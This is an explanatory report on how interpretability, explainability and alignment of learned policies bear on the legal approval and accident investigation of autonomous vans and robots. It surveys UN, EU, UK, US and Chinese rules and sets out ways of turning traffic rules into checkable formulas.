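# Interpretability, explainability and alignment for autonomous machines that act under law

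## The two questions the law puts to an autonomous machine

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements, with no person steering. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery robots, many drones and newer kinds of household robot. In more and more of these machines, a neural network trained on examples chooses the movements. Such a network can contain billions of internal numbers, which nobody can read as instructions. Three fields of research deal with these networks. Interpretability studies what goes on inside them, explainability gives people an account of why a system acted as it did, and alignment tries to make a system pursue the aims and keep the limits that people or the law set for it. Traffic law, product-safety law and injury law already apply where these machines move. How far their lawful use depends on the research is an open question.

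A hypothetical accident shows what people want to know. An unoccupied delivery van is driving down a residential street on a wet evening when a nine-year-old boy steps out between two parked cars. Nobody sees the van slow almost to a halt, then speed up, knock him down and break his leg. It stops twenty metres further on.

The case is a variant of the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving vehicle hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, with no witnesses. *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), a report from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, presents it as a counterpoint to the trolley problem, the puzzle about whom to hit when a collision is unavoidable. The Molly problem is about what should happen after the collision, an issue that many people have a stake in.

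| Who asks | What they want to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Approving authority | Is this type of van safe enough for public streets? Should its permit stand? | Before release, and again after an accident |
| Operator | Can the rest of the fleet go out tomorrow? What needs fixing? | Before and after |
| Accident investigator | What did the sensors pick up, what did the software make of it, and why did the van speed up? | After |
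| Court | Did someone breach a duty or sell a defective product, and did that injure the boy? | After |
| The boy and his parents | What happened, why, and who pays? | After |

All of this amounts to two tasks: deciding beforehand whether to trust the machine, and examining afterwards what it did and why. They need different evidence, because the decision covers a huge range of situations that have not happened yet, while the examination covers a few seconds that have. A record of a million safe miles, for example, helps with the decision but does not show why this van sped up.

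In practice, the second task affects the first. On November 9, 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, said it had opened a query into 2,895 vehicles of the robotaxi company Waymo. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a defect could make the cars slow or stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drive past it. Most of the violations came after Waymo said its software fix was complete, though the company says it has had no citations since March. NHTSA wants to know whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It is hard to be confident in the fix without knowing what caused those incidents.

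Balcombe (2022), chair of the ITU group that worked on the Molly problem, presented survey results on what people expect the software to be able to recall. Of the respondents, 96 percent expected it to recall whether it detected Molly, 91 percent whether it detected her as a human, and 98 percent whether it took mitigating action. Software without such recall should not drive, according to 73 percent. Swissinfo reported that the survey was conducted online, so the figures may reflect the views of people who care about the subject more than those of the general public.

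### Who answers for the machine

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, distinguishes the legal status of AI systems from the legality of their actions. AI systems lack legal personhood, the status that lets a human being or a company hold rights and owe duties, so nobody can sue or fine a self-driving van. Yet their actions still either comply with the law or violate it. Kolt's example is a set of software agents working for a start-up, but the distinction also applies to a van that runs a red light.

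The van also doesn't count as its owner's agent in the legal sense, as an employee might. Kolt's earlier article, *Governing AI Agents* (2025), reports an apparent consensus on this for the common law, though some scholars dissent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that current doctrine instead traces the harm to a principal, someone who bears the obligations and whom the injured party can pursue. This is hard when a system has no principal or has outlived it, but not when a van has a known manufacturer and a permit.

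Since July 1, 2026, a police officer in California who sees a driverless car commit an apparent traffic violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer. The officer may leave it in the vehicle where the registration and insurance papers are kept. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV, the state's motor vehicle department, within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. A manufacturer that fails to do so may lose its permit.

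The law could change. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed statutes that deny AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises them as premature. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts similar bills in 12 states since 2022 and also argues for leaving the question open. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines an intermediate proposal, in which the law would place duties directly on AI systems without giving them rights. Even then, someone would have to establish whether the machine had met its duty, so both tasks would remain.

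### From camera image to movement

Engineers use the word "policy" for the program that turns what a machine senses into what it does next. How much an investigator can learn about the van depends heavily on how its makers built that program.

A modular system divides the work among separate parts, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists in their usual order. Perception detects and classifies objects and estimates their position and speed. Prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, planning picks a path for the vehicle, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. The parts pass along outputs that a person can read, such as a box around each object and a line for its expected path. Suppose the van's log shows that it detected a pedestrian eight metres ahead, forecast that the pedestrian would step back to the kerb, and planned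 to speed up. The investigator would then suspect the prediction part, because the van detected the pedestrian correctly but forecast the wrong movement.

An end-to-end system replaces those parts with one learned network. Its log contains the camera images, the throttle commands and the many unlabeled numbers the network computes in between.

Designers give up the labels partly because modular systems are weak where the modules connect. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a perception module may be optimized for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and a prediction module may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) points out that end-to-end systems also have fewer components, but names their lack of interpretability as a significant challenge. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous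 Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader version of this trade-off, in which designs that reason with explicit symbols are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned designs typically scale better.

The two types overlap. The term "end-to-end" is now used for different designs, including many systems that keep internal stages but train them jointly for the final driving behaviour. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats these modular end-to-end designs as a way to address the limits of both types. Such a system may still produce a box around the boy, but if the planner uses other internal signals instead of the box, a correct box does not show why the van moved.

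A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a language model. Developers use VLAs mostly for robots, and increasingly to plan a car's path. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) uses a simple example in which a VLA named π0.5 has to find the black bowl beside a ramekin and move it onto a plate. A run through such a model goes roughly as follows, based on the general scheme in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026).

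1. Cameras deliver colour images. On many robots, sensors also report the position of each joint.
2. A visual encoder, a network with earlier training on images and their captions, converts each patch of the image into a list of numbers.
3. An adapter brings those lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The patches that show the bowl now stand in one sequence with the words of the instruction, and the language model processes them together.
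4. An action decoder turns the result into movement. Some decoders cut each range of motion into small bins and pick a bin as if it were the next word in a sentence. π0.5 uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and transforms them into a smooth motion.
5. The output is often a chunk, a short series of movements computed from a single look at the scene. The motors carry it out, and the cycle starts again.

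*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that π0.5 makes a coarse decision step by step and then generates the fine movements of a chunk in parallel.

In symbols, the policy is a probability distribution

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)$$

over the action $a_t$ at time $t$, given everything observed so far, $o_{\le t}$, and the instruction $l$. The letter $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers. Most VLAs acquire them by imitation. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise

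$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)\right],$$

where the average runs over recorded demonstrations. Put plainly, training makes the demonstrators' movements more probable. The formula has no term for harm and none for a legal rule. If the policy is careful around children, it picked that up from its examples or from the earlier training on web data.

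### What changes when the model moves a body

A bad sentence from a chatbot can do damage, but there is usually time to catch it before anyone acts on it. Li and colleagues point out that no content filter can undo a machine's movement, and that a small error early in a long series of movements can grow into a large one.

The next difficulty is that a machine can detect a hazard in time and still stop too late to prevent the harm. In one case in *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a robot misjudges a distance while watering a plant and spills water on a radio. A fast detector recognised the hazard and ordered a halt at 2.33 seconds, and the water hit the radio at 2.60 seconds. Delays elsewhere in the system added 1.56 seconds, so the robot did not stop until 3.89 seconds. A slower reasoning model took 7.11 seconds to assess the same scene and wrongly concluded that it was safe.

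*When Delay Meets Drift* adds that delay is more harmful in combination with other problems. Suppose a gripper normally clears a glass by ten centimetres. A shifted object that reduces the clearance by six centimetres does no harm, and neither does a delay that reduces it by six, but together they cause the gripper to break the glass. Testing the scene and the hardware separately would not have revealed this failure.

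Bystanders such as the boy have not chosen to involve themselves with the van, unlike the operator who runs it and the customers who order from it. ITU warns that manufacturers left to their own discretion might completely neglect the interests of pedestrians and cyclists.

An autonomous van also has no neutral "off" state. If it stops dead, it becomes an obstacle, whereas a chatbot that refuses to answer mostly leaves things as they were. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists immobilised vehicles and hard braking among the events companies must report. Companies must also direct their fleets out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message, and a van that has shut itself down there cannot comply.

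### Interpretability, explainability and alignment

Each of these words answers a different question about the van.

The interpretability question is what the states inside the model represent and how they produce the movement. Engineers might replay the accident through the network and find a pattern of activity that appears whenever a child is near the road. One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many separate features.

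Explainability concerns whether a person can get an account of why the van acted as it did. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as information that someone can understand and that serves as a reason, or part of one, for an outcome. It sorts the people who need explanations into three groups: end-users and society at large, technical staff, and regulators together with insurers. A parent wants a plain sentence, while a developer wants fine detail about the model. Nothing in the definition requires the reason to be the true one. The narrower term "faithful explanation" refers to an explanation that reports what actually produced the action.

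The question of alignment is whether the van pursues the aims and keeps the limits that people set for it. When the limits come from law, Kolt calls this legal alignment, "designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles, and methods". Completing the task is not enough. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) collects robot runs that broke a safety limit while completing their task, in one case through a spike in contact force that ended within a single control step.

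A machine can be interpretable, explainable or aligned without being either of the other two. Suppose the engineers find the pattern for "child", see that it was active the whole time, and trace how other signals outweighed it. The van is then interpretable, at least on this point, but it still ran the boy over, and his parents can do little with a plot of network activity. Suppose instead that the van's app displays "Slowed for pedestrian, path clear, continued", a sentence from a separate text generator that has no link to the throttle. That is an explanation of a sort, quite possibly a false one, but nobody can interpret the van's network, and the van still broke the rules. A third van might always wait until the boy has crossed, and so be aligned in this respect, even though its network is opaque and it gives no explanation.

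Researchers have begun to measure some of this separately. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) uses videos of a household robot causing harm, such as starting a kitchen fire, to test VLAs in two ways. The first test checks whether the model's internal activity departs from a calm baseline around the time the harm becomes visible. The second checks whether the model's first proposed movement goes towards the danger or away from it. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, like the van whose network registered the child.

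### Prerequisites, or useful extras?

There are two views on what this means for the law. The first is that a machine should not be on a public street if nobody can read or question its workings and nobody has aligned its conduct with the rules. Omeiza and colleagues hold a version of this view for explainability, which they call an important requirement for autonomous vehicles. On the engineering side, *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* warns that the loss of interpretability raises concerns about debugging, verification and safety guarantees.

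Balcombe's 73 percent were answering a question about recall, so the survey supports records in general, but interpretability only for some designs. In a modular van, an ordinary recorder can store whether the software detected a pedestrian, but an end-to-end van may have no "pedestrian" output to store unless someone first works out how to read it from the network.

On the second view, performance, records and liability are enough. Authorities license human drivers without examining their brains. They could likewise test machines thoroughly, record everything, and make the company pay for any harm, if necessary under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. Waymo has used the performance part of this argument. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the company's claim that its vehicles have 95 percent fewer serious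 crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human-driven vehicles.

Despite those figures, the California DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026, because they kept entering construction zones. Software with a good average can evidently still handle one kind of situation badly. But the ban is weaker evidence for the first view than it may seem. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the company has to provide evidence that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return. It could presumably do that with driving tests alone, without anyone looking inside the model.

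The two views differ on whether tests can reach the rare situations that matter, and whether a recording is enough to find a cause and repair it. Earlier corrective measures had not kept Waymo's cars out of the construction zones, which is at least a reason to doubt that a recording is enough. Liability does not settle the disagreement either, because strict liability could pay for the boy's leg without anyone learning why the van sped up, and the operator would still not know whether the rest of the fleet can go out tomorrow.

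## What approval rules require before release

The rules for approving a van like this one for the road mostly follow the second view. They require evidence that it drives safely and a recorder that stores driving data. They seldom require an explanation of a particular movement, and rules that make approval depend on anyone being able to interpret the model are hard to find. The exceptions come mainly from EU law on machines and on AI, and most do not apply to vehicles.

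### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum where governments agree vehicle standards adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems (ADS), meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. The rules are set out in two documents that share a technical core but differ in legal effect, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for the EU, Japan, South Korea and others that require an authority's approval before a vehicle type goes on sale. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country in that group decides whether to turn it into law.

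Regulation 185 is not in force yet. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from July 30 to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period closes, around the end of January 2027. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected the framework to take effect within about a month.

To get approval, the van's maker needs a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and reducing risks from the first design to daily operation. Auditors check these procedures. The maker also has to describe the conditions the van can handle, including road types, speed limits, weather and lighting, so it must decide whether to include a residential street on a wet evening. It tests the van in simulation, on a closed track and on real roads, and has to show that the simulator is credible.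 Tests in which a simulated child always stops at the kerb, for example, would prove little. The maker puts the results into a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the authority may respond with an audit or a demand for more tests. After release, the maker has to monitor the fleet and investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences. The van must also carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), the recorder an investigator would consult after the accident.

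Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets out these duties based on the January draft of GTR 26. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) notes that the drafters changed some details before the vote on Regulation 185, including the data-recording specifications.

An automated driving system (ADS) must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and notes that the draft sets no numerical thresholds and prescribes no particular technology. An end-to-end network therefore faces the same requirements as a modular system. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on company procedures, the safety case and monitoring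 than on strict pass/fail tests.

Makers even have some freedom in deciding what "competent and careful" means. A proposed passage in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have them explain how they determine and apply the standard, without treating any one approach as better than another. One company could compare crash rates, while another could model how quickly an attentive driver would brake for the boy. The authority would learn from either explanation how the company defines and applies the standard, but not how the van's network makes a decision.

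Monitoring after release can also rely entirely on measures that anyone can compute without access to the model. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of simple warning measures on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a registry of vehicle-rule documents, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

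### Do the UN rules reach inside the model?

Neither Sidley's account of the draft nor Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026), written after the vote, lists a duty to explain individual decisions or to show how a network reaches them, though several provisions and proposals come close.

Sidley reports that one requirement is for the recorder's data to come in standard formats, with information from the manufacturer on how to interpret the data. An investigator could then learn that a certain code means "pedestrian detected", but not why the van sped up after recording it.

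Another is a proposal from SAE, an engineering standards body, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises. If the system is involved in a collision during the maker's road tests before approval, the maker would have to analyse and explain the root cause. If the system contributed to the collision, the maker would also have to show how it had dealt with the causes. This would amount to a duty to explain, but only for crashes before approval. The boy's accident would fall under the reporting rules for vehicles already in service.

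In December 2025, during the drafting, the associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, OICA and CLEPA, submitted a paper to clarify a statement on the use of artificial intelligence, according to the title listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the draft guidance document that accompanies both sets of rules as explanations and examples that introduce no new obligations. Governments could adopt the guidance in March 2027 at the earliest, according to the timetable in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

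Some governments want approval rules to require more. In 2022, France's expert called transparency the basis for trust in AI and said it was important to be able to check that such systems work properly, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence*. But the following year, the carmakers' association argued that existing vehicle rules still worked for machine learning as carmakers then used it, and Canada's expert favoured technology-neutral requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

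Japan reopened the issue in October 2026, less than four months after the vote. In its paper on end-to-end systems, Japan acknowledges benefits such as flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps. It is concerned, however, that the systems are black boxes, with little visibility into their decisions, problems with reproducibility, and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposes to identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the text.

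Japan's concern about root causes points to a weakness in the current rules. They require the van's maker to investigate a serious occurrence, but apparently do not require it to build a van that allows a conclusive investigation. The maker could follow every procedure and still report that it does not know why the network sped up.

The Netherlands has suggested a different remedy, an "AI management system" that would work alongside existing safety procedures and govern how a company handles its training data, develops and tests its models, and controls changes to them. GlobalAutoRegs describes it as regulating AI through organisational processes instead of technical requirements. An auditor could then find out which videos of children were in the training set, but not what the network had learned from them. The proposal is also meant to avoid a new approval for each model update. Another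 paper in GlobalAutoRegs describes the current position as stricter, since regulated driving systems do not learn on the road and a retrained model counts as a new version that must be validated and assessed again.

A British paper of September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision on how to assess them. An added duty to explain decisions would need such a provision from the start, because an assessor would otherwise have no way to tell whether a plausible explanation was true.

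### EU law on machines and on AI

The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to their recitals, these rules follow the UN approach of supplementing performance requirements and tests with documentation from the manufacturer. The main instrument for other machines is the EU Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 20, 2027. It covers most robots but excludes motor vehicles that go through type approval.

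One rule in Annex III of the regulation appears to require insight into the model. Under this rule, machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operate with some autonomy must be able to record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of their software-based safety systems. These data must be kept for a year.

The recording rule covers only the safety system. Suppose a learned policy moves a household humanoid's arms, while a separate, conventional program cuts the power when contact force gets too high. The log might show when the force limit tripped, but not why the policy reached towards a child. It is also debatable whether a network counts as "self-evolving" if its training ended at the factory. The data serve only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine conforms to the regulation, so an injured person who wants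 them has to rely on other law, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive.

An ergonomics rule in the same annex requires an autonomous machine of this kind, where relevant, to communicate its planned actions to its operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". Of the provisions compared here, this one most directly requires the machine itself to explain its actions. But it covers plans, not past accidents, and the explanation is for operators. The wording also does not clearly rule out an explanation that, like the message in the van's app, has no link to what causes the machine's actions.

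The EU AI Act requires more of the systems it classes as high-risk. They must log events automatically, be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and allow users to oversee and stop them. The maker must also document the system's general logic and main design choices. An outside assessor can request access to the trained model, including its parameters, only when other ways to verify conformity have failed. None of the other laws discussed here gives as much access to a system's inner workings. Even so, the Act does not require the maker to make the parameters intelligible.

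The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, such as those in hiring or lending. The boy could not use this right because it applies only to listed uses, and driving is not one of them.

The Act exempts vehicles that go through EU type approval, such as the van, from nearly all of these duties. It instead requires the Commission to take the duties into account when it writes future vehicle rules, so logging and transparency duties could still reach vehicles that way. The original 2024 text required machinery to meet the duties in full, but robot makers will need to check whether that still holds after the amendments of July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), those amendments postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

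### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same safety standard as the UN. The government must write safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company commits an offence if it withholds certain safety information or gives false information, and the Act creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. Gardner expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements, but as of July 2026 the government still had to write secondary legislation on approval, operator licensing and monitoring.

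During the review that led to the Act, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, received a recommendation that automated systems should be open to interrogation after an incident, which goes further than keeping records. In the van's case, an investigator could then use the system to answer questions that the recording alone does not, such as whether the van would have stopped if the boy had been taller or the street had been dry.

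Answering such questions doesn't necessarily require anyone to interpret the network's internal workings. If the company has kept the exact software version and the sensor data, it can change one detail of the scene, run the software again and see whether the van still speeds up. This would show which details affect the decision, but not how the network gets from those details to the decision. The main objection to a duty of this kind is probably Canada's argument for technology-neutral rules. The duty is easier to meet with a modular system, so it could discourage designs that drive better. Supporters can reply that the duty is neutral in form, because it specifies what investigators must be able to find out and leaves the design to the company.

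The United States has no comparable federal approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against general safety standards, and as of May 2026 no federal safety rule specifically covered ADS, Inside Global Tech reports. GTR 26 does not change this by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is supposed to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and to notify the forum if it finds it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly" will not copy the text into its regulations, partly because federal standards must be specific and objective, while the UN rules are flexible by design.

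NHTSA is meanwhile updating its voluntary guidance. The topics it proposed in July 2026 include safety cases, work zones, compliance with different states' laws, and data capture and reporting. None of the chapter titles that GlobalAutoRegs lists mentions explanations or the model's internal workings. The comment period runs until July 31, 2027, and final guidance will come after that.

California does require a permit. Its vehicle code requires manufacturers to test the technology before public use and to include a separate device that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. These requirements, together with the incident reports and police notices described earlier, give the state plenty of information about what a vehicle did. The DMV can also ask for more when something goes wrong, as it did with Waymo.

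China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 is more specific. It applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027, and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, after a failure, vehicles that need no human fallback must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in the current lane, depending on how severe the failure is. An inspector can check compliance by watching the vehicle.

| Instrument | Performance evidence | Records | Explanation | Inner workings | Date of application |
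|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Safety case, audits, simulation, track and road tests | DSSAD, reports on occurrences | No known duty for individual decisions | No known duty | About the end of January 2027, unless too many countries object |
| GTR 26 | As in Regulation 185 | As in Regulation 185 | As in Regulation 185 | As in Regulation 185 | Adopted June 24, 2026; needs national law |
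| EU Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment by the maker; outside assessor if a learned system performs a safety function | Decision data from safety systems, for one year | Planned actions and reasons, to operators, where relevant | No | January 20, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management and testing | Automatic logs | Enough for users to interpret the output | Assessor's access to the trained model as a last resort | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028; mostly not for vehicles |
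| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety of careful and competent human drivers | Details left to secondary legislation | Safety information, but not reasons for single decisions | No | Main parts await secondary legislation |
| US federal rules | Self-certification to general vehicle standards | Crash reports, under an NHTSA order of 2021 | No | No | Now |
| California | Testing and a permit | Sensor data from before a collision, incident reports | No general duty | No | Now |

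The table broadly supports the reading that the law requires results and records, but seldom explanations. It is less certain that this holds in practice, because a safety case has to persuade the authority. An authority that doubts whether tests cover enough rare situations could ask how the network recognises a child, which would favour a maker that understands its model well. But the authority is also free to accept further simulation instead. Since countries that apply Regulation 185 recognise one another's approvals, the authority that asks for the least explanation may end up deciding for the rest.

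### The machines with the thinnest rules

The UN rules cover road vehicles, so a delivery robot that travels on the pavement normally falls outside them. In the EU, it comes under the Machinery Regulation. In the United States, it comes under state laws, which tend to regulate its size and speed more than its software. Pennsylvania's 2020 law, for instance, allows delivery devices weighing up to 550 pounds without cargo to use pedestrian areas at up to 12 miles an hour. A robot of that weight and speed could badly injure the boy, yet its maker does not have to produce anything like the safety case that Regulation 185 requires for a van.

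Home humanoids are in a similar position to vans, although they work closer to people. Under the Machinery Regulation, an outside body has to assess learned systems that perform a safety function. If the humanoid's force limit and emergency stop run on conventional software, the maker can generally do the assessment itself, even when a VLA chooses every movement. There is a good argument for this rule, because a simple force limit is much easier to verify than a VLA, and the rule gives makers a reason to include a force limit. But a force limit won't stop a humanoid from gently putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove. The maker still has to consider such hazards in its own risk assessment, but no outside body has to check how the VLA handles them.

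In the United States, a household robot generally needs no approval before it goes on sale. The federal consumer-safety agency can seek a recall if the robot is dangerous, but in practice this often happens only after the robot has hurt someone.

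## Writing legal rules so that a machine can be checked against them

Legislators write traffic codes for people, who fill the gaps with common sense. Before an authority can use software to check thousands of hours of a van's driving against the code, someone has to fill those gaps with numbers and definitions. Whoever chooses them partly decides what counts as lawful driving.

### From a sentence to a score

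The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national codes, requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to avoid a collision if it suddenly slows or stops. It doesn't specify a distance. To turn the rule into a test, engineers list the quantities that determine whether a collision would happen: the speeds of both vehicles, the gap between them, the time the rear vehicle needs to respond, and how hard each vehicle brakes. The rear vehicle can measure the speeds and the gap, but not how hard the vehicle ahead will brake, so someone has to assume a figure.

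A well-known formula comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. It assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the van behind keeps accelerating for its whole response time and then brakes at a rate it can always manage. The minimum distance is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

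where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, $\rho$ is the van's response time, $a$ its acceleration during that time, $b_r$ its braking and $b_f$ the braking of the front car.

Suppose both vehicles drive at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The van accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². During its response time the van travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs another 21²/(2 × 4), or 55.125 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 20²/(2 × 8), or 25 metres. The van therefore needs a gap of 10.25 + 55.125 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. If it follows at 35 metres, it breaks the rule by about 5.4 metres.

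That shortfall can serve as a score. Signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about quantities that change over time, subtracts the required gap from the actual gap $d(t)$ at every moment and takes the lowest value of the trip:

$$\text{score} = \min_t \left[\, d(t) - d_{\min}(t) \,\right]$$

A negative score means that the van broke the rule at least once. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) points out that this kind of score suits duties like keeping a "sufficient" distance, because it shows both whether the van complied and by how much it met or missed the requirement.

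The verdict depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the van can always brake at 4.5 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap falls to about 34 metres, and the van now passes at 35 metres. At 3 m/s², perhaps on a wet street, the required gap rises to almost 59 metres. If the van brakes at 4 m/s² but the front car is assumed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap is 32 metres.

The inventors of RSS wanted regulators to set these values. The UN rules appear to leave much of the choice to the maker, who has a commercial reason to choose optimistic values, since a long gap slows the van and encourages other drivers to cut in. An authority that receives a perfect pass rate should probably also ask for the braking figures and the wet-road tests behind them.

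### Rules about order in time

If a rule requires the van to keep a safe distance at every moment, the van breaks it when another driver cuts in and leaves a gap of only 15 metres. Temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, can express a fairer rule: whenever the gap becomes too short, the van must restore a safe distance within, say, three seconds.

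The duty to stop for a school bus also depends on order. Let $s$ mean "the bus has its stop signals on" and $h$ mean "the van has halted for it". Then the rule is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big[(s \land h) \rightarrow (h \;\mathbf{W}\; \lnot s)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{W}$ means "until, if that ever happens". In words, once the van has halted, it stays halted for as long as the signals are on. A second formula would require it to halt in the first place. A cruder test that asks only whether the van stopped would pass a van that stops and then drives on while children are crossing.

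Manas and colleagues list translations of German motorway rules and of right-of-way rules at urban intersections. In one project, researchers used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify rules such as safe distance. Encoding a whole traffic code takes a lot of work, so researchers often start with a small part.

### Rules that conflict

Suppose a truck has stopped in the van's lane, and the only way past is across a solid line. A "rulebook" handles this by ranking the rules. The van compares its plans on the most important rule first, and uses a lower rule only to choose between plans that do equally well on the higher ones.

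If the ranking is "avoid collisions", then "don't cross a solid line", then "make progress", the van waits behind the truck for as long as the truck stays there. Swapping the last two rules makes the van cross the line as soon as the oncoming lane is clear, but it would also cross to pass a car that is only slightly slow.

Britain's Highway Code deals with this by writing an exception into the rule. A driver may cross the solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is necessary and safe. The exception is more precise than a general ranking, but the encoder now has to define "necessary" and "stationary", because a truck waiting at a red light is also stationary.

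### Verdicts with a legal reason

Logic programs can identify which rule the van broke and whether an exception applied, which a judge can't learn from a score of −5.4 metres. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) translates Highway Code rules on junctions into Logical English, a restricted form of English that can be converted into the logic programming language Prolog.

One of these rules requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap before moving off. In the simulation, a vehicle stops, then queries the program to check whether it may enter the junction. The program can list, in readable English, the steps that led to its answer. Monitoring agents record possible violations, and a later stage checks whether an exception excuses them or a penalty is due.

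The simulation had three roads and two intersections, and the program assumed the sensor readings were correct. In the van's case, the logic program can give the real reasons for a movement only if it chose the movement itself. If a neural network chose the movement and the program only checked the result, the program can explain why the movement was unlawful but not why the network chose it.

### What resists translation

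The Highway Code separates rules with "MUST", which rest on statutes, from softer advice that drivers "should" do something or take extra care. Sartor and colleagues note that people know how to deal with the softer terms, while a machine may need extra common-sense rules. Even the stop-sign rule contains the phrase "safe gap", which requires another formula with its own assumptions.

"Careful" is harder to write as a checkable rule, because a driver has to take care before there is anything to brake for. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV on her way to school. She had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before it hit her, and that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human would have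 hit her at about 14. The car did well on braking alone, but a careful driver might have been going slower than 17 mph to begin with, because other children and a crossing guard were nearby. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools at such times.

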